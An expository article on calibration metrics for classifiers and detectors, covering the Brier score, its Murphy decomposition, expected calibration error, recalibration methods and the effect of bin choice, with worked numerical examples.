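# Brier score and expected calibration error for multi-class and multi-label detectors

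## Calibration, and three kinds of detector

In machine learning, a detector is a program that takes an item, such as an email, an X-ray or a clinical note, and outputs how likely it is that some property applies: that the email is spam, say, or that the tumour is malignant. The output is usually a number between 0 and 1. Calibration is what allows a person to take that number at face value. A detector is calibrated when, among all the items to which it gives a score of 0.8, the property applies to 80 percent, and when the same holds for every other score. With Y = 1 standing for "the property applies", the condition reads

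P(Y = 1 | score = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1.

The vertical bar means "given". The left-hand side is the share of positives among items with score p, and calibration requires that share to equal p.

Researchers mostly use two metrics to judge such scores. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome. The expected calibration error (ECE) groups predictions by probability and averages the gap between predicted probability and observed frequency across the groups. The two metrics can rank the same detectors in opposite order.

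Brier, at the US Weather Bureau, proposed the Brier score in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950) so that forecasters would gain nothing by stating a chance of rain they did not believe. *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning* (Pakdaman Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht, 2015) introduced expected calibration error (ECE) for yes/no outcomes, and *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) applied it to networks that choose among many classes. Researchers have since proposed about ten new calibration metrics a year, according to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025), which lists 82.

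Calibration is a property of a group of items. Lane points out that if two items both score 0.7 and only one is positive, the score is off by 0.3 for the positive item and by 0.7 for the negative one, and neither error shows whether 0.7 was a good probability. If ten items score 0.7 and seven are positive, the score exactly matches the fraction of positives.

### A thousand items

Suppose a detector gives scores to 1,000 items and uses only three values.

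| Score | Items | Positive items | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 600 | 90 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 300 | 120 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 80 | 0.80 |

In all, 290 items are positive, so the base rate (the share of items to which the property applies) is 0.29.

A reliability diagram plots the first and last columns as points, with the score on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency on the vertical axis. If a detector is calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal. Here the point for 0.1 lies slightly above it, because positives occur more often than the score implies, and the points for 0.5 and 0.9 each lie 0.10 below it. The scores at both ends are too extreme, since 0.1 should have been 0.15 and 0.9 should have been 0.80. This is usually called overconfidence, while underconfidence means that scores are too close to the middle. The score of 0.5 is simply too high.

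Many authors draw a histogram of the scores next to the diagram because the points alone do not show that one stands for 600 items and another for 100.

Tables of this kind are older than either measure. *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) reproduces one from 1920, in which the forecaster Cleve Hallenbeck sorted 123 rain forecasts into ten ranges of probability. Rain followed 8 of the 15 forecasts between 40 and 49 percent, a rate of 53 percent. Most of his forecasts were also a little too low.

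The errors matter when someone acts on the scores. Suppose a false alarm is four times as bad as a miss. Silva Filho and colleagues explain that, with calibrated scores, the best policy is to act only above a threshold of 4/(4+1) = 0.8. The group at 0.9 is above that threshold, and its scores predict 90 hits and 10 false alarms, with the false alarms as bad as 40 misses. The group actually yields 80 hits and 20 false alarms, and those false alarms are as bad as 80 misses, so acting on the group is no better than ignoring it.

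### Accuracy and ranking

Calibration is easy to confuse with accuracy and ranking ability. Accuracy is the share of items a detector gets right after its scores are converted to yes/no answers, for instance by counting 0.5 and above as yes. Ranking ability, which statisticians call discrimination, is the extent to which positive items score higher than negative ones. A common measure of it is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive item scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

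A detector can be calibrated and still be useless. One that gave all 1,000 items a score of 0.29 would match the observed frequency exactly but would not distinguish between any of the items. Ullah and Zhang (2024) make this point in *Labels in Extremes* about any classifier that only returns the base rate.

A detector can also fail in the opposite way, by ranking items well but giving badly calibrated probabilities. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) examines ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. On 894 patients it reached an AUROC of 0.91. Dividing every probability by 100 would leave the AUROC at 0.91, but no patient's probability would exceed 1 percent, so surgeons who followed the often recommended threshold of 10 percent would offer advanced surgery to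 nobody. The AUROC stays the same because it depends only on which of two items has the higher score, and any strictly increasing change to the scores preserves every such comparison, as a short proof in *proxymate* (2026) shows.

Pakdaman Naeini and colleagues found a less contrived case in simulated data. A support vector machine ranked 1,000 test items almost perfectly (AUROC 1.00 after rounding) and classified 99 percent of them correctly, but its scores differed from the observed frequencies by 0.14 on average.

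### What the three kinds of detector output

The formula for calibration assumes one score per item and one yes/no fact to compare it with. Only the simplest detectors fit that description.

A multi-class detector chooses one label from several mutually exclusive classes. For each item it outputs a vector of probabilities, one per class, that sum to 1. For a flower, these might be 0.7 for *Iris setosa*, 0.1 for *versicolor* and 0.2 for *virginica*. A neural network first computes a raw number, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function then raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total. Because the probabilities must sum to 1, a class can gain probability only if others lose it. With several classes, Y can be defined in more than one way. Guo and colleagues check only whether the class with the highest probability is correct, but one can also check each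 class separately, or the whole vector at once.

A multi-label detector makes a separate yes/no prediction for each label, and any number of labels can apply to the same item. Examples include tagging news articles by topic and assigning diagnosis and procedure codes to clinical notes. Neural versions typically compute one logit per label and pass it through a sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−logit)), so each label gets its own probability and the probabilities need not sum to 1. Calibration is then defined for each label separately. Among the notes for which the detector gives a certain code a probability of 0.3, that code should apply to 30 percent.

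One dataset in *How to Estimate Whether You Have Found Several Needles in a Haystack* (Henning, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) has 8,930 medical codes and about 53,000 notes. That makes some 470 million yes/no decisions, and the right answer to nearly all of them is no. Ullah and Zhang study problems in which the labels can run to millions, such as product recommendation and online advertising. An advertiser needs more than a ranking of the ads, because the value of showing one depends on the actual probability that it succeeds.

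An object detector draws a box around each object it finds in an image. In *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025), each box has an objectness score, which is the probability that it contains any object, and a vector of class probabilities. The confidence is the product of objectness and class probability, so a box with objectness 0.8 and a probability of 0.9 for "runway" has a confidence of 0.72. The raw output can include thousands of boxes, many of them overlapping. Non-maximum suppression then discards the less confident of two boxes that overlap too much.

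Even after that, a single image can yield hundreds of detections, as Campi, Tondo and colleagues (2026) note in *Leveraging Multi-Rater Annotations to Calibrate Object Detectors in Microscopy Imaging*. They therefore treat each detection, rather than each image, as the unit to check. Y = 1 now means that the box matches a real object. By convention, a predicted box counts as a match if the area it shares with the true box, divided by the area the two cover together, reaches some threshold, often 0.5. At a stricter threshold of 0.75, fewer boxes count as matches, so the same scores come out as more overconfident (or less underconfident), although the detector has not changed. An object that the detector missed has no box and no score, so a check of the detections leaves it out.

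### Bins, and what a sample can show

The thousand items are convenient because they have only three distinct scores among them. Real networks can output any value between 0 and 1, and typically no two items get the same score. Only one item may have a score of 0.8137, so the observed frequency at that score is either 0 or 1. The standard remedy is to divide the range of scores into bins, such as 0.8 to 0.9, and compare the mean score in each bin with the share of positives there.

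The result is an estimate, because the true frequency at each score is defined over the whole population the items come from, and a sample only approximates it. Lane therefore uses "calibration curve" only for the true relation and "reliability diagram" for the plot of binned data. An estimator is a rule for computing such an estimate. Its bias is the difference between its average estimate over many repeated samples and the true value, and its variance measures how much its estimates vary from sample to sample.

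Narrow bins give noisier estimates because they contain fewer items. If the true frequency at a score of 0.9 is 0.80, the share of positives among 100 items will typically differ from 0.80 by about 0.04. Among 10 items it will typically differ by about 0.13, which is more than the 0.10 gap between the score and the true frequency.

Wide bins introduce bias. With all 1,000 items in one bin, the mean score is 0.30 and the observed frequency is 0.29, so calibration looks nearly perfect even though each of the three groups is off by 0.05 or 0.10. More data of the same kind would not help, because errors in opposite directions would still cancel inside the bin. As Guo and colleagues note, the observed share in a bin is an unbiased estimator, but only of the frequency in the bin as a whole, which may be quite different from the frequency at any particular score inside it.

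Reliability diagrams can be sensitive to the number of bins. In *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021) drew diagrams for rain forecasts at Niamey, Niger, over one rainy season, using 9, 10 and 11 equal-width bins. The three diagrams differ drastically, even though they use the same forecasts and rainfall data.

### Recalibration

When a diagram shows a consistent fault, recalibration can often correct the scores without retraining the detector. It fits a function that maps the old probabilities to better ones, using held-out data that the detector did not train on. Training data would be misleading because a large network gets almost all of it right, so even extreme confidence looks justified.

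Histogram binning does this most literally. It sorts the held-out items into bins and replaces every score in a bin with the share of positives found there. If the thousand items were the held-out set, with one bin for each score, 0.1 would become 0.15, 0.5 would become 0.40 and 0.9 would become 0.80. The three groups stay in the same order, so the ranking does not change, but accuracy does. With 0.5 and above counted as yes, the original scores give 710 right answers and the new ones give 770, because the middle group has moved below the threshold. Calibration on these items is now perfect by construction, so the new scores need to be tested on fresh ones. When a bin covers many different scores, the method also erases the differences between them, which loses some of the ranking.

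Temperature scaling changes the scores much less freely. It divides all the logits by a single positive number T, the temperature, before the softmax or sigmoid turns them into probabilities. A T above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme, and a T below 1 makes them more extreme. In a multi-class network the largest logit remains the largest, so the predicted class and the accuracy don't change. Guo and colleagues choose the T that minimises the log loss on held-out data. Log loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true class.

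In the example the logits are −2.20, 0 and 2.20, and the best T is about 1.31. Dividing the logits by T moves 0.1 to 0.16 and 0.9 to 0.84, both in the right direction. It cannot change the middle group, whose logit is zero, so 0.5 stays at 0.5 when it should be 0.40. Platt scaling, the older method from which temperature scaling derives, also adds a constant to the logits, so it could shift the middle group.

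Guo and colleagues tested a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, and found that its confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 16.5 percentage points, as measured by ECE. Histogram binning reduced the ECE to 2.7 points, and temperature scaling, which fits only one parameter, reduced it to 1.3.

Their networks were overconfident, as neural networks in general were said to be for some years, but Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that a later generation of image classifiers is underconfident on ordinary test images. ConvNeXt, for example, was right 86.2 percent of the time on the large image collection ImageNet but stated too little confidence, with an ECE of 0.094. Temperature scaling cut that to 0.016. This correction depends on new data resembling the held-out set. When Hekler and colleagues severely corrupted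 the images with noise and similar damage, temperature scaling left EVA, another of the newer models, worse calibrated than no correction did, by 0.034 at the highest level of corruption.

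## The Brier score and its parts

The Brier score is the simpler of the two metrics to compute, because it treats every item separately and needs no bins. Take a yes/no detector and n items. Let pᵢ be the score of item i, and let yᵢ be 1 if the property applies to that item and 0 if it does not. Then

BS = (1/n) Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²,

where Σᵢ means "add up over all items". A detector that gives 1 to every positive and 0 to every negative gets a Brier score of 0, and one that is always certain and always wrong gets 1. Answering 0.5 every time yields 0.25 whatever happens, since each error is then exactly 0.5.

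Of the 1,000 items, 600 have a score of 0.1. The 90 positives among them each add 0.9² = 0.81 to the sum of squared errors, and the 510 negatives add 0.01 each, for a total of 78. The 300 items at 0.5 add 0.25 each, or 75 in total. At 0.9, the 80 positives add 0.01 each and the 20 negatives add 0.81 each, for a total of 17. The sum is 170, and dividing by 1,000 gives a Brier score of 0.170. More than half of it comes from the 110 items on which the detector was confident and wrong.

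### One name, several scales

Brier wrote his formula for any number of mutually exclusive classes and summed the squared errors over all of them:

BS = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₖ (pᵢₖ − yᵢₖ)²,

where yᵢₖ is 1 for the class that occurred and 0 for every other class k. This version runs from 0 to 2, because a forecast that is certain and wrong is off by 1 on the class it named and by 1 again on the class that occurred. Brier treated "rain" and "no rain" as two classes, so his scores for yes/no events are exactly twice those that most people would compute today. On his scale the thousand items score 0.340.

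Both scales are still in use, sometimes within one program. By default, *sklearn.metrics.brier_score_loss*, from the Python library scikit-learn, halves the sum when there are two classes but not when there are more. Version 1.7 added an option to choose the scale. The Rubix ML library's *Brier Score* flips the sign so that higher is better, with a range from −2 to 0. Other implementations divide the sum by the number of classes. PyHealth, a library for medical models, has a version that uses only the highest class probability. It squares the difference between that probability and 1 if the class was right, or 0 if it was wrong.

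The differences are large. Take the flower with probabilities of 0.7 for *setosa*, 0.1 for *versicolor* and 0.2 for *virginica*, and compare it with a detector that guesses uniformly among ten equally common classes:

| Convention | Flower is *setosa* | Flower is *versicolor* | Uniform guess, 10 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum over classes | 0.14 | 1.34 | 0.90 |
| Half the sum | 0.07 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
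| Mean over classes | 0.047 | 0.447 | 0.09 |
| Top class only | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.09 |

The 0.90 in the last column is the summed Brier score of a uniform guess. A uniform guess over K classes is off by 1 − 1/K on the class that occurs and by 1/K on each of the other K − 1 classes. The squared errors add up to (1 − 1/K)² + (K − 1)/K², which simplifies to 1 − 1/K. With a thousand classes, the summed score is 0.999. Averaging over classes instead gives a score of about 0.001, which a reader used to yes/no detectors would mistake for a nearly perfect one.

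A reader who knows the number of classes can convert between the first three rows. This doesn't work for the top-class version, which uses only the highest probability. If the flower turned out to be *virginica*, the summed score would be 1.14, lower than for *versicolor* because the detector gave *virginica* more probability. The top-class score would be 0.49 for either species.

For multi-label detectors, the mean over labels is the natural choice because the probabilities do not share a fixed total. Prati and Johari (2026) prove in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* that averaging over items first or labels first gives the same result. However, a long list of rare labels pulls that result towards zero.

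### Why honesty gives the best expected score

Brier's aim of rewarding honest forecasts now has a name. A proper scoring rule is a score whose expected value is best when the forecaster reports the true probabilities. The proof for the Brier score takes one line of algebra. Suppose an event has true probability q and the forecaster reports p. With probability q the event happens and the squared error is (1 − p)², and otherwise the squared error is p². The expected score is

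q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

Multiplying out the left side gives p² − 2pq + q, and adding and subtracting q² turns that into the right side. The forecaster controls only p, which appears only in (p − q)². That term is zero when p = q and positive otherwise, so the honest report is the unique best one. Statisticians call such a rule strictly proper.

Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, gives the example of an email that has a 0.7 probability of being spam. Reporting 0.7 gives an expected Brier score of 0.21. Reporting 0.9 or 0.5 gives 0.25, so exaggerating by 0.2 and hedging by 0.2 both worsen the expected score by 0.04.

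The Brier score has to square the error to reward honest reports. With the plain distance between p and the outcome, an honest report of 0.7 would have an expected error of 0.42, while claiming certainty would lower it to 0.30. Prati and Johari note that among simple powers of the error, only the square is proper. Log loss is also proper, but it penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. In Roitman's comparison, a report of 0.99 for an event that fails to happen gets a Brier score of 0.98 and a log loss of 4.6.

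With several classes, the same algebra applies to each class. The expected summed score is Σₖ (pₖ − qₖ)² plus a term that depends only on the true probabilities, so the vector of true probabilities is again the unique best report.

The top-class version loses this property. Suppose a flower is equally likely to be *setosa* or *versicolor* and cannot be *virginica*. The true probabilities, (0.5, 0.5, 0), get a top-class score of 0.25 whichever species it is. The vector (0.33, 0.33, 0.34) gives the highest probability to *virginica*, the impossible species, yet scores 0.34², or about 0.12. A detector can therefore halve its top-class Brier score by deliberately choosing a wrong class with low confidence. On the summed version, the true probabilities score better, at 0.50 compared with 0.67.

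### Reliability, resolution and uncertainty

Two detectors can have the same Brier score for different reasons. Brier noted that a good match between forecast and observed probabilities does not show how useful the forecasts are, because that also depends on how often the forecaster gives probabilities near 0 or 1. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy published the identity now used to separate these two properties, refining earlier versions by Sanders and himself.

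The derivation in *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) reuses the algebra from the proof of propriety. Sort the items into groups that share a score. Group k has score pₖ, observed frequency qₖ and a share wₖ of all items. Within the group, a fraction qₖ of the items have a squared error of (1 − pₖ)² and the rest have pₖ², so the average is (pₖ − qₖ)² + qₖ(1 − qₖ), exactly as before. Averaging over the groups gives

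BS = Σₖ wₖ(pₖ − qₖ)² + Σₖ wₖqₖ(1 − qₖ).

The first sum is the reliability term, the squared gap between score and observed frequency. The second is the refinement error, the loss that remains after perfect recalibration. It is large when the groups are mixed and zero when each contains only positives or only negatives.

Murphy's version splits the refinement error further. Let ȳ be the base rate. The outcomes as a whole have variance ȳ(1 − ȳ). Some of that variance lies within the groups, and the rest lies between them because their frequencies differ. The within-group part is the refinement error, which therefore equals the total minus the between-group part:

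BS = Σₖ wₖ(pₖ − qₖ)² − Σₖ wₖ(qₖ − ȳ)² + ȳ(1 − ȳ)
= reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Uncertainty depends only on the base rate and is the Brier score of a detector that predicts the base rate for every item. Resolution measures how far the outcome rates in the detector's groups differ from the base rate, and a higher value is better. A lower value is better for the reliability term, despite its name.

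On the thousand items, where ȳ is 0.29, the groups contribute as follows:

| Score | Share of items | Observed frequency | Reliability | Resolution | Refinement error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.0015 | 0.0118 | 0.0765 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.0030 | 0.0036 | 0.0720 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.0010 | 0.0260 | 0.0160 |
| Total | 1.0 | 0.29 | 0.0055 | 0.0414 | 0.1645 |

Uncertainty is 0.29 × 0.71 = 0.2059. The Brier score is reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty, or 0.0055 − 0.0414 + 0.2059 = 0.170. The group at 0.9 holds a tenth of the items but accounts for nearly two thirds of the resolution.

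Miscalibration can matter to a user and still add little to the Brier score, because the miscalibration term is squared. Here the term is only about 3 percent of the Brier score, but its square root is 0.074, so the detector's scores are off by roughly 7 percentage points. In the earlier example of false alarms and misses, an error of that size is enough to make acting on the top group pointless.

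Replacing each score with its observed frequency removes the reliability term and leaves the refinement error of 0.1645. *Proper Calibeating* (2026) describes this remainder as the lowest Brier score attainable with the given grouping. *Deep Probability Estimation* (2021) uses "refinement" for this loss, as this report does, but Roitman uses the word for resolution, where higher is better.

The decomposition shows that a detector can have a better Brier score than another and still be worse calibrated. A detector that gave all thousand items 0.29 would have a reliability term of zero and a Brier score of 0.2059. The detector in the table is worse calibrated but has a lower Brier score, because its resolution more than makes up for its miscalibration. An older edition of the scikit-learn documentation contains the common misreading that the lower the Brier score, "the better the predictions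 are calibrated".

A detector can also be informative but poorly calibrated. Roitman describes a spam filter tested on 1,000 emails, 600 of them spam. It gives a spam probability of 0.95 to 500 emails, of which 400 are spam, and 0.05 to the other 500, of which 200 are spam. Roitman calls this filter highly informative, and the spam rates of the two groups do differ, giving a resolution of 0.04. But the reliability term is 0.0725, so the Brier score is 0.2725, worse than the 0.24 of a filter that gives 0.6 to every email. Recalibration would lower the informative filter's score to 0.20, better than the constant filter's.

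Resolution ignores direction, as Prati and Johari point out. A detector that gives 0 to every positive and 1 to every negative has the highest possible resolution, because its two groups separate the outcomes perfectly. Its failure appears only in the reliability term, which equals 1. High resolution thus means that the scores contain information that some recalibration could use, even if the scores are currently reversed.

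### Skill and the base rate

Whether 0.170 is a good score depends on the uncertainty term. The Brier skill score makes the comparison explicit:

BSS = 1 − BS/uncertainty = (resolution − reliability)/uncertainty.

The Brier skill score is 1 for a perfect detector, 0 for one that does only as well as always predicting the base rate, and negative for one that does worse. For the thousand items, it is 1 − 0.170/0.2059, or about 0.17, and perfect recalibration would raise it to 0.20.

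Dividing by the reference score also removes the factor of two between conventions, as long as both scores use the same convention. Brier's article includes ten rain forecasts that score 0.19 on his doubled scale. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a constant forecast of 0.3 would have scored 0.42. The skill score is therefore 0.55 on either scale. It also depends slightly on the choice of reference. The rate of 0.3 was known only afterward, and a forecaster who relied on a long-run rate of 0.2 would have scored 0.44, which gives a skill score of 0.57.

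The raw Brier score can improve while the detector becomes less useful. Splitting the score by outcome, as Prati and Johari do, shows how. In the example, the average squared error is 0.358 among positives and 0.093 among negatives, and weighting these by 0.29 and 0.71 gives 0.170. If the same detector is used where only 10 percent of items are positive, and positives and negatives each keep the same spread of scores, the Brier score falls to 0.120 because negatives, which have the lower average error, make up more of the items. But always answering 0.10 would score 0.090, so the skill score drops from 0.17 to −0.33. Only 15 percent of the items scored 0.5 are now positive, and the reliability term rises from 0.0055 to 0.042.

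Fixed standards for a "good" Brier score are unsafe because the score of a constant forecast depends on the base rate. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) lists 0.20 as a sign of good calibration. That may be reasonable for questions with a base rate near one half, but at a base rate of 10 percent, it is more than twice the 0.09 scored by always forecasting 10 percent.

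Nel's results show why the reference is useful. He asked five language models from late 2025 to forecast 300 prediction-market questions, 40 percent of which resolved as yes. Only Claude Opus 4.5 beat the reference, and only slightly, with a skill score of 0.057. The other four scored between −0.80 and −0.41.

The lowest of these figures, GPT-5.2-XHigh's skill score of −0.80, is probably due in part to a misunderstanding of the prompt. The prompt asked for the probability that the answer was yes, and the model gave a figure below 50 percent for only one question. Yet it answered 65 percent of the questions correctly, which required answering no many times. It seems to have reported confidence in its own answer, so a confident and correct "no" was scored as a confident and wrong "yes". No scoring rule can detect this mix-up, so the score is accurate for the probabilities the model gave but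 is a poor measure of its knowledge.

### The total needs no bins, but the parts do

The Brier score is an average of one number per item, so its value on a random sample is an unbiased estimate of its value over the whole population, and its sampling error is easy to calculate. With a thousand items like those in the example, the total score would typically differ from the population value by about 0.008.

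That is more than the entire reliability term, so we can learn little about two detectors' calibration by comparing their total Brier scores on separate samples. Testing both on the same items makes the comparison much more precise. If the recalibration function came from other data, the improvement of 0.0055 would have a standard error of about 0.002.

The parts are harder to estimate because they depend on the true frequency at each score, which the data only approximate. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) gives formulas for the resulting sampling variance. The same noise also biases the estimated parts. The estimates are still fairly good when there are few distinct scores and many items at each, as in the example. Murphy's early work used data of this kind. Weather forecasters issued round values such as 0.1 or 0.2, so he could group the forecasts by exact value.

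Grouping by exact value fails with a neural network because nearly every group holds a single item. Prati and Johari show that if all scores are distinct, the reliability term equals the whole Brier score and resolution equals uncertainty, so the identity still holds but is uninformative.

The paper's example has four items, with scores of 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8 and outcomes of 0, 0, 1 and 1. The two items at 0.5 share a group with an observed frequency of 0.5, and the reliability term is 0.02. If the score of the one with outcome 1 moves from 0.5 to 0.51, the two items no longer share a group. The Brier score barely changes, from 0.145 to 0.143, but the reliability term rises from 0.02 to 0.143.

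Bins prevent this collapse, at the price of an identity that no longer adds up. Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe (2008), in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, show that when scores vary inside a bin, two more terms appear:

BS = reliability − resolution + uncertainty + WBV − WBC.

The first three terms now use the mean score and observed frequency of each bin. WBV, the within-bin variance, is the average squared distance of the scores from their bin's mean. WBC, the within-bin covariance term, is twice the average product of the score's deviation from its bin's mean score and the outcome's deviation from the bin's observed frequency. WBC is above zero when higher scores within bins go with more positives. Both terms are zero if all scores within each bin are equal.

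Putting all thousand items into one bin shows how much these terms can matter. The errors of the three groups nearly cancel, so the reliability term is only 0.0001. Resolution is zero because there is only one bin. The three traditional parts add up to 0.206, well above the true Brier score of 0.170. Adding the within-bin variance of 0.072 and subtracting the covariance term of 0.108 gives 0.206 + 0.072 − 0.108 = 0.170.

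Stephenson and colleagues found the same pattern in 4,928 forecasts of whether sea surface temperatures in the equatorial Pacific would be above normal. The true Brier score was 0.19, but with a single bin the three parts added up to 0.25. Reliability and resolution both grew with the number of bins. Stephenson and colleagues propose counting the two extra terms as part of resolution, which makes resolution vary much less with the number of bins. In the thousand-item example, this generalized resolution is 0.036 with one bin and 0.041 with three, while ordinary resolution goes from 0 to 0.041.

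The reliability term depends on the number of bins. For the same scores and outcomes, it is 0.0001 with one bin and 0.0055 with three.

Roitman recommends the reliability term as a "principled, binning-free alternative to ECE". His formula is the average of (p − ȳₚ)², where ȳₚ is the true frequency of positives among all items with score p. The true calibration error averages the absolute values of the same gaps instead of their squares. Neither quantity involves bins when defined over the whole population, but both need bins or a substitute when ȳₚ is estimated from a sample. Without either, the reliability term of a network with distinct scores equals its Brier score.

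Instead of binning the scores, one can estimate the event frequency at each score by fitting a curve that never decreases as the score rises. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) proposes the miscalibration part of the Brier score, computed from this curve, as a calibration metric. This removes the need to choose a number of bins, but it assumes that a higher score never means a lower event frequency.

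## Expected calibration error and the choice of bins

The reliability term of the Brier score averages the squared gaps between predicted scores and observed frequencies. Expected calibration error (ECE) averages the absolute gaps, which it estimates by grouping predictions into bins, so its value depends on the bins as well as the detector. In one constructed case, the same predictions have an ECE of 0.003 with ten bins and 0.465 with twenty.

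### True calibration error

ECE is an estimate of a quantity that belongs to the whole population. Let q(p) be the true frequency of positives among all items with score p, so that the gap at p is |p − q(p)|. Researchers use three summaries of these gaps, called norms:

- L1 norm: the average of |p − q(p)|
- L2 norm: the square root of the average of (p − q(p))²
- maximum norm: the largest |p − q(p)| at any score that occurs

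The averages are over the population, so common scores count more than rare ones. "True calibration error" usually means the L1 version. The L2 version is the square root of the reliability term, and Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) call it simply the calibration error in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*.

If the frequencies among the thousand items were the true ones, the L1 error would be 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.07. The L2 error would be √0.0055, or about 0.074, and the maximum would be 0.10. The three always increase in this order, unless the gap is the same everywhere, in which case they are equal. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, prefer L2 because it is more sensitive to extremely poor calibration, which tends to do more harm. Guo and colleagues suggest the maximum for high-risk uses, where the worst case matters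 most.

### From scores to a single number

A sample does not reveal q(p), so ECE replaces it with the frequency in a bin:

1. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into bins.
2. Put each item into the bin that contains its score.
3. In each bin, compute the mean score and the share of positives.
4. Multiply the absolute difference between the two by the bin's share of all items, and add up the results.

As a formula, with n items in all and n_b of them in bin b,

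ECE = Σ_b (n_b/n) |mean score in b − observed frequency in b|.

For a multi-class network, the score is usually the probability of the top class, and an item counts as positive if that class is correct. Roelofs and colleagues point out that expected calibration error (ECE) is not an expectation in the statistical sense, and they prefer to read the E as "estimated".

Expected calibration error is easier to compute with totals. A bin's mean score times its number of items is the sum of its scores, so each bin contributes the absolute difference between that sum and its number of positives, divided by n.

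| Score | Sum of scores | Positives | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60 | 90 | −30 |
| 0.5 | 150 | 120 | +30 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 80 | +10 |

If each score has its own bin, the ECE is (30 + 30 + 10)/1,000 = 0.07. If all the scores share one bin, positive and negative errors cancel before the absolute value is taken, and the ECE is |−30 + 30 + 10|/1,000 = 0.01.

*Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (Nixon, Dusenberry et al., 2019) gives an extreme example of how the number of bins can change the ECE. A classifier makes 450 predictions with confidence 0.52, all wrong, and 550 with confidence 0.58, all right. Ten equal-width bins put all of them between 0.5 and 0.6, where the mean confidence is 0.553 and the accuracy is 0.55, so the ECE is 0.003. Twenty bins have an edge at 0.55, which separates the two groups. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are then 0.52 and 0.42, and the ECE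 is 0.465.

Any fixed set of bins can hide calibration error. Kumar and colleagues prove that for any choice of bins, some population has a binned error of zero and a true error of at least 0.49. For example, in a narrow bin around 0.5, the scores in the lower half could always turn out negative and those in the upper half always positive. Every score would be off by about 0.5, but the errors would cancel and the bin would look perfectly calibrated.

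With unlimited data, binning can lower the measured calibration error but never raise it. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) gives a one-line proof for the L1 norm: the absolute value of a sum is never larger than the sum of the absolute values. Kumar and colleagues prove the same for the other norms. In a finite sample, noise can push the estimate above the true error.

### How many bins

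By the same inequality, splitting a bin in two on a fixed sample can raise the ECE or leave it unchanged, but cannot lower it. Going from 10 equal-width bins to 20 splits every bin, so the ECE cannot fall. Going from 10 to 15 moves most of the edges, so the ECE can rise or fall.

The ECE becomes useless when the bins are so fine that each holds a single item. If tiny differences made all thousand scores distinct and they were binned this way, the ECE would equal the mean absolute error, 0.308, and the reliability term would equal the whole Brier score. When items with equal scores share a bin, the ECE is 0.07.

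Kumar and colleagues tested how the number of bins affects the measured calibration error of an ImageNet classifier recalibrated with Platt scaling. They set the boundaries of equal-mass bins on 5,000 images and measured the L2 error on another 25,000. The error was about 0.02 with 15 bins and rose significantly as they added more. They conclude that the true error is at least twice the 15-bin figure. But noise also grows as each bin holds fewer images, so hidden miscalibration may not explain the whole rise.

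The number of bins does not always matter much. *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026) compares recalibration methods for networks that assign a class to every pixel of an image. Recomputing ECE with 20, 30, 40 and 50 bins changed most values only slightly and left the ranking of the methods stable, probably because each image supplies so many pixels that even narrow bins contain many predictions.

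The best number of bins grows with the size of the sample, as Roelofs and colleagues found in simulations, but it also depends on the distribution of the scores and on the unknown curve q(p). Posocco and Bonnefoy (2021), in *Estimating Expected Calibration Errors*, use the square root of the number of items. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) shows that the number of bins has to grow more slowly than the number of items if the estimate is to work without assumptions about the data, and cites a proposal by Futami and Fujisawa to let it grow with the cube root. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) applies Sturges' rule, an old formula for histograms: take the base-2 logarithm of the number of items, add 1 and round up. These rules diverge quickly:

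| Rule | 1,000 items | 50,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| Square root | 32 | 224 |
| Cube root (constant of 1) | 10 | 37 |
| Sturges | 11 | 17 |

Using too many bins makes miscalibration harder to detect. According to *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing*, once the bins are fine enough to resolve the miscalibration, the signal-to-noise ratio of a calibration test is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of bins, so using four times as many bins halves the ratio.

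### Equal width or equal mass

Equal-width bins cover equal ranges of probability. According to Roelofs and colleagues, the most popular choice is 15 bins, each about 0.067 wide. Equal-mass bins hold equal numbers of items, so their edges are closer together where scores are denser.

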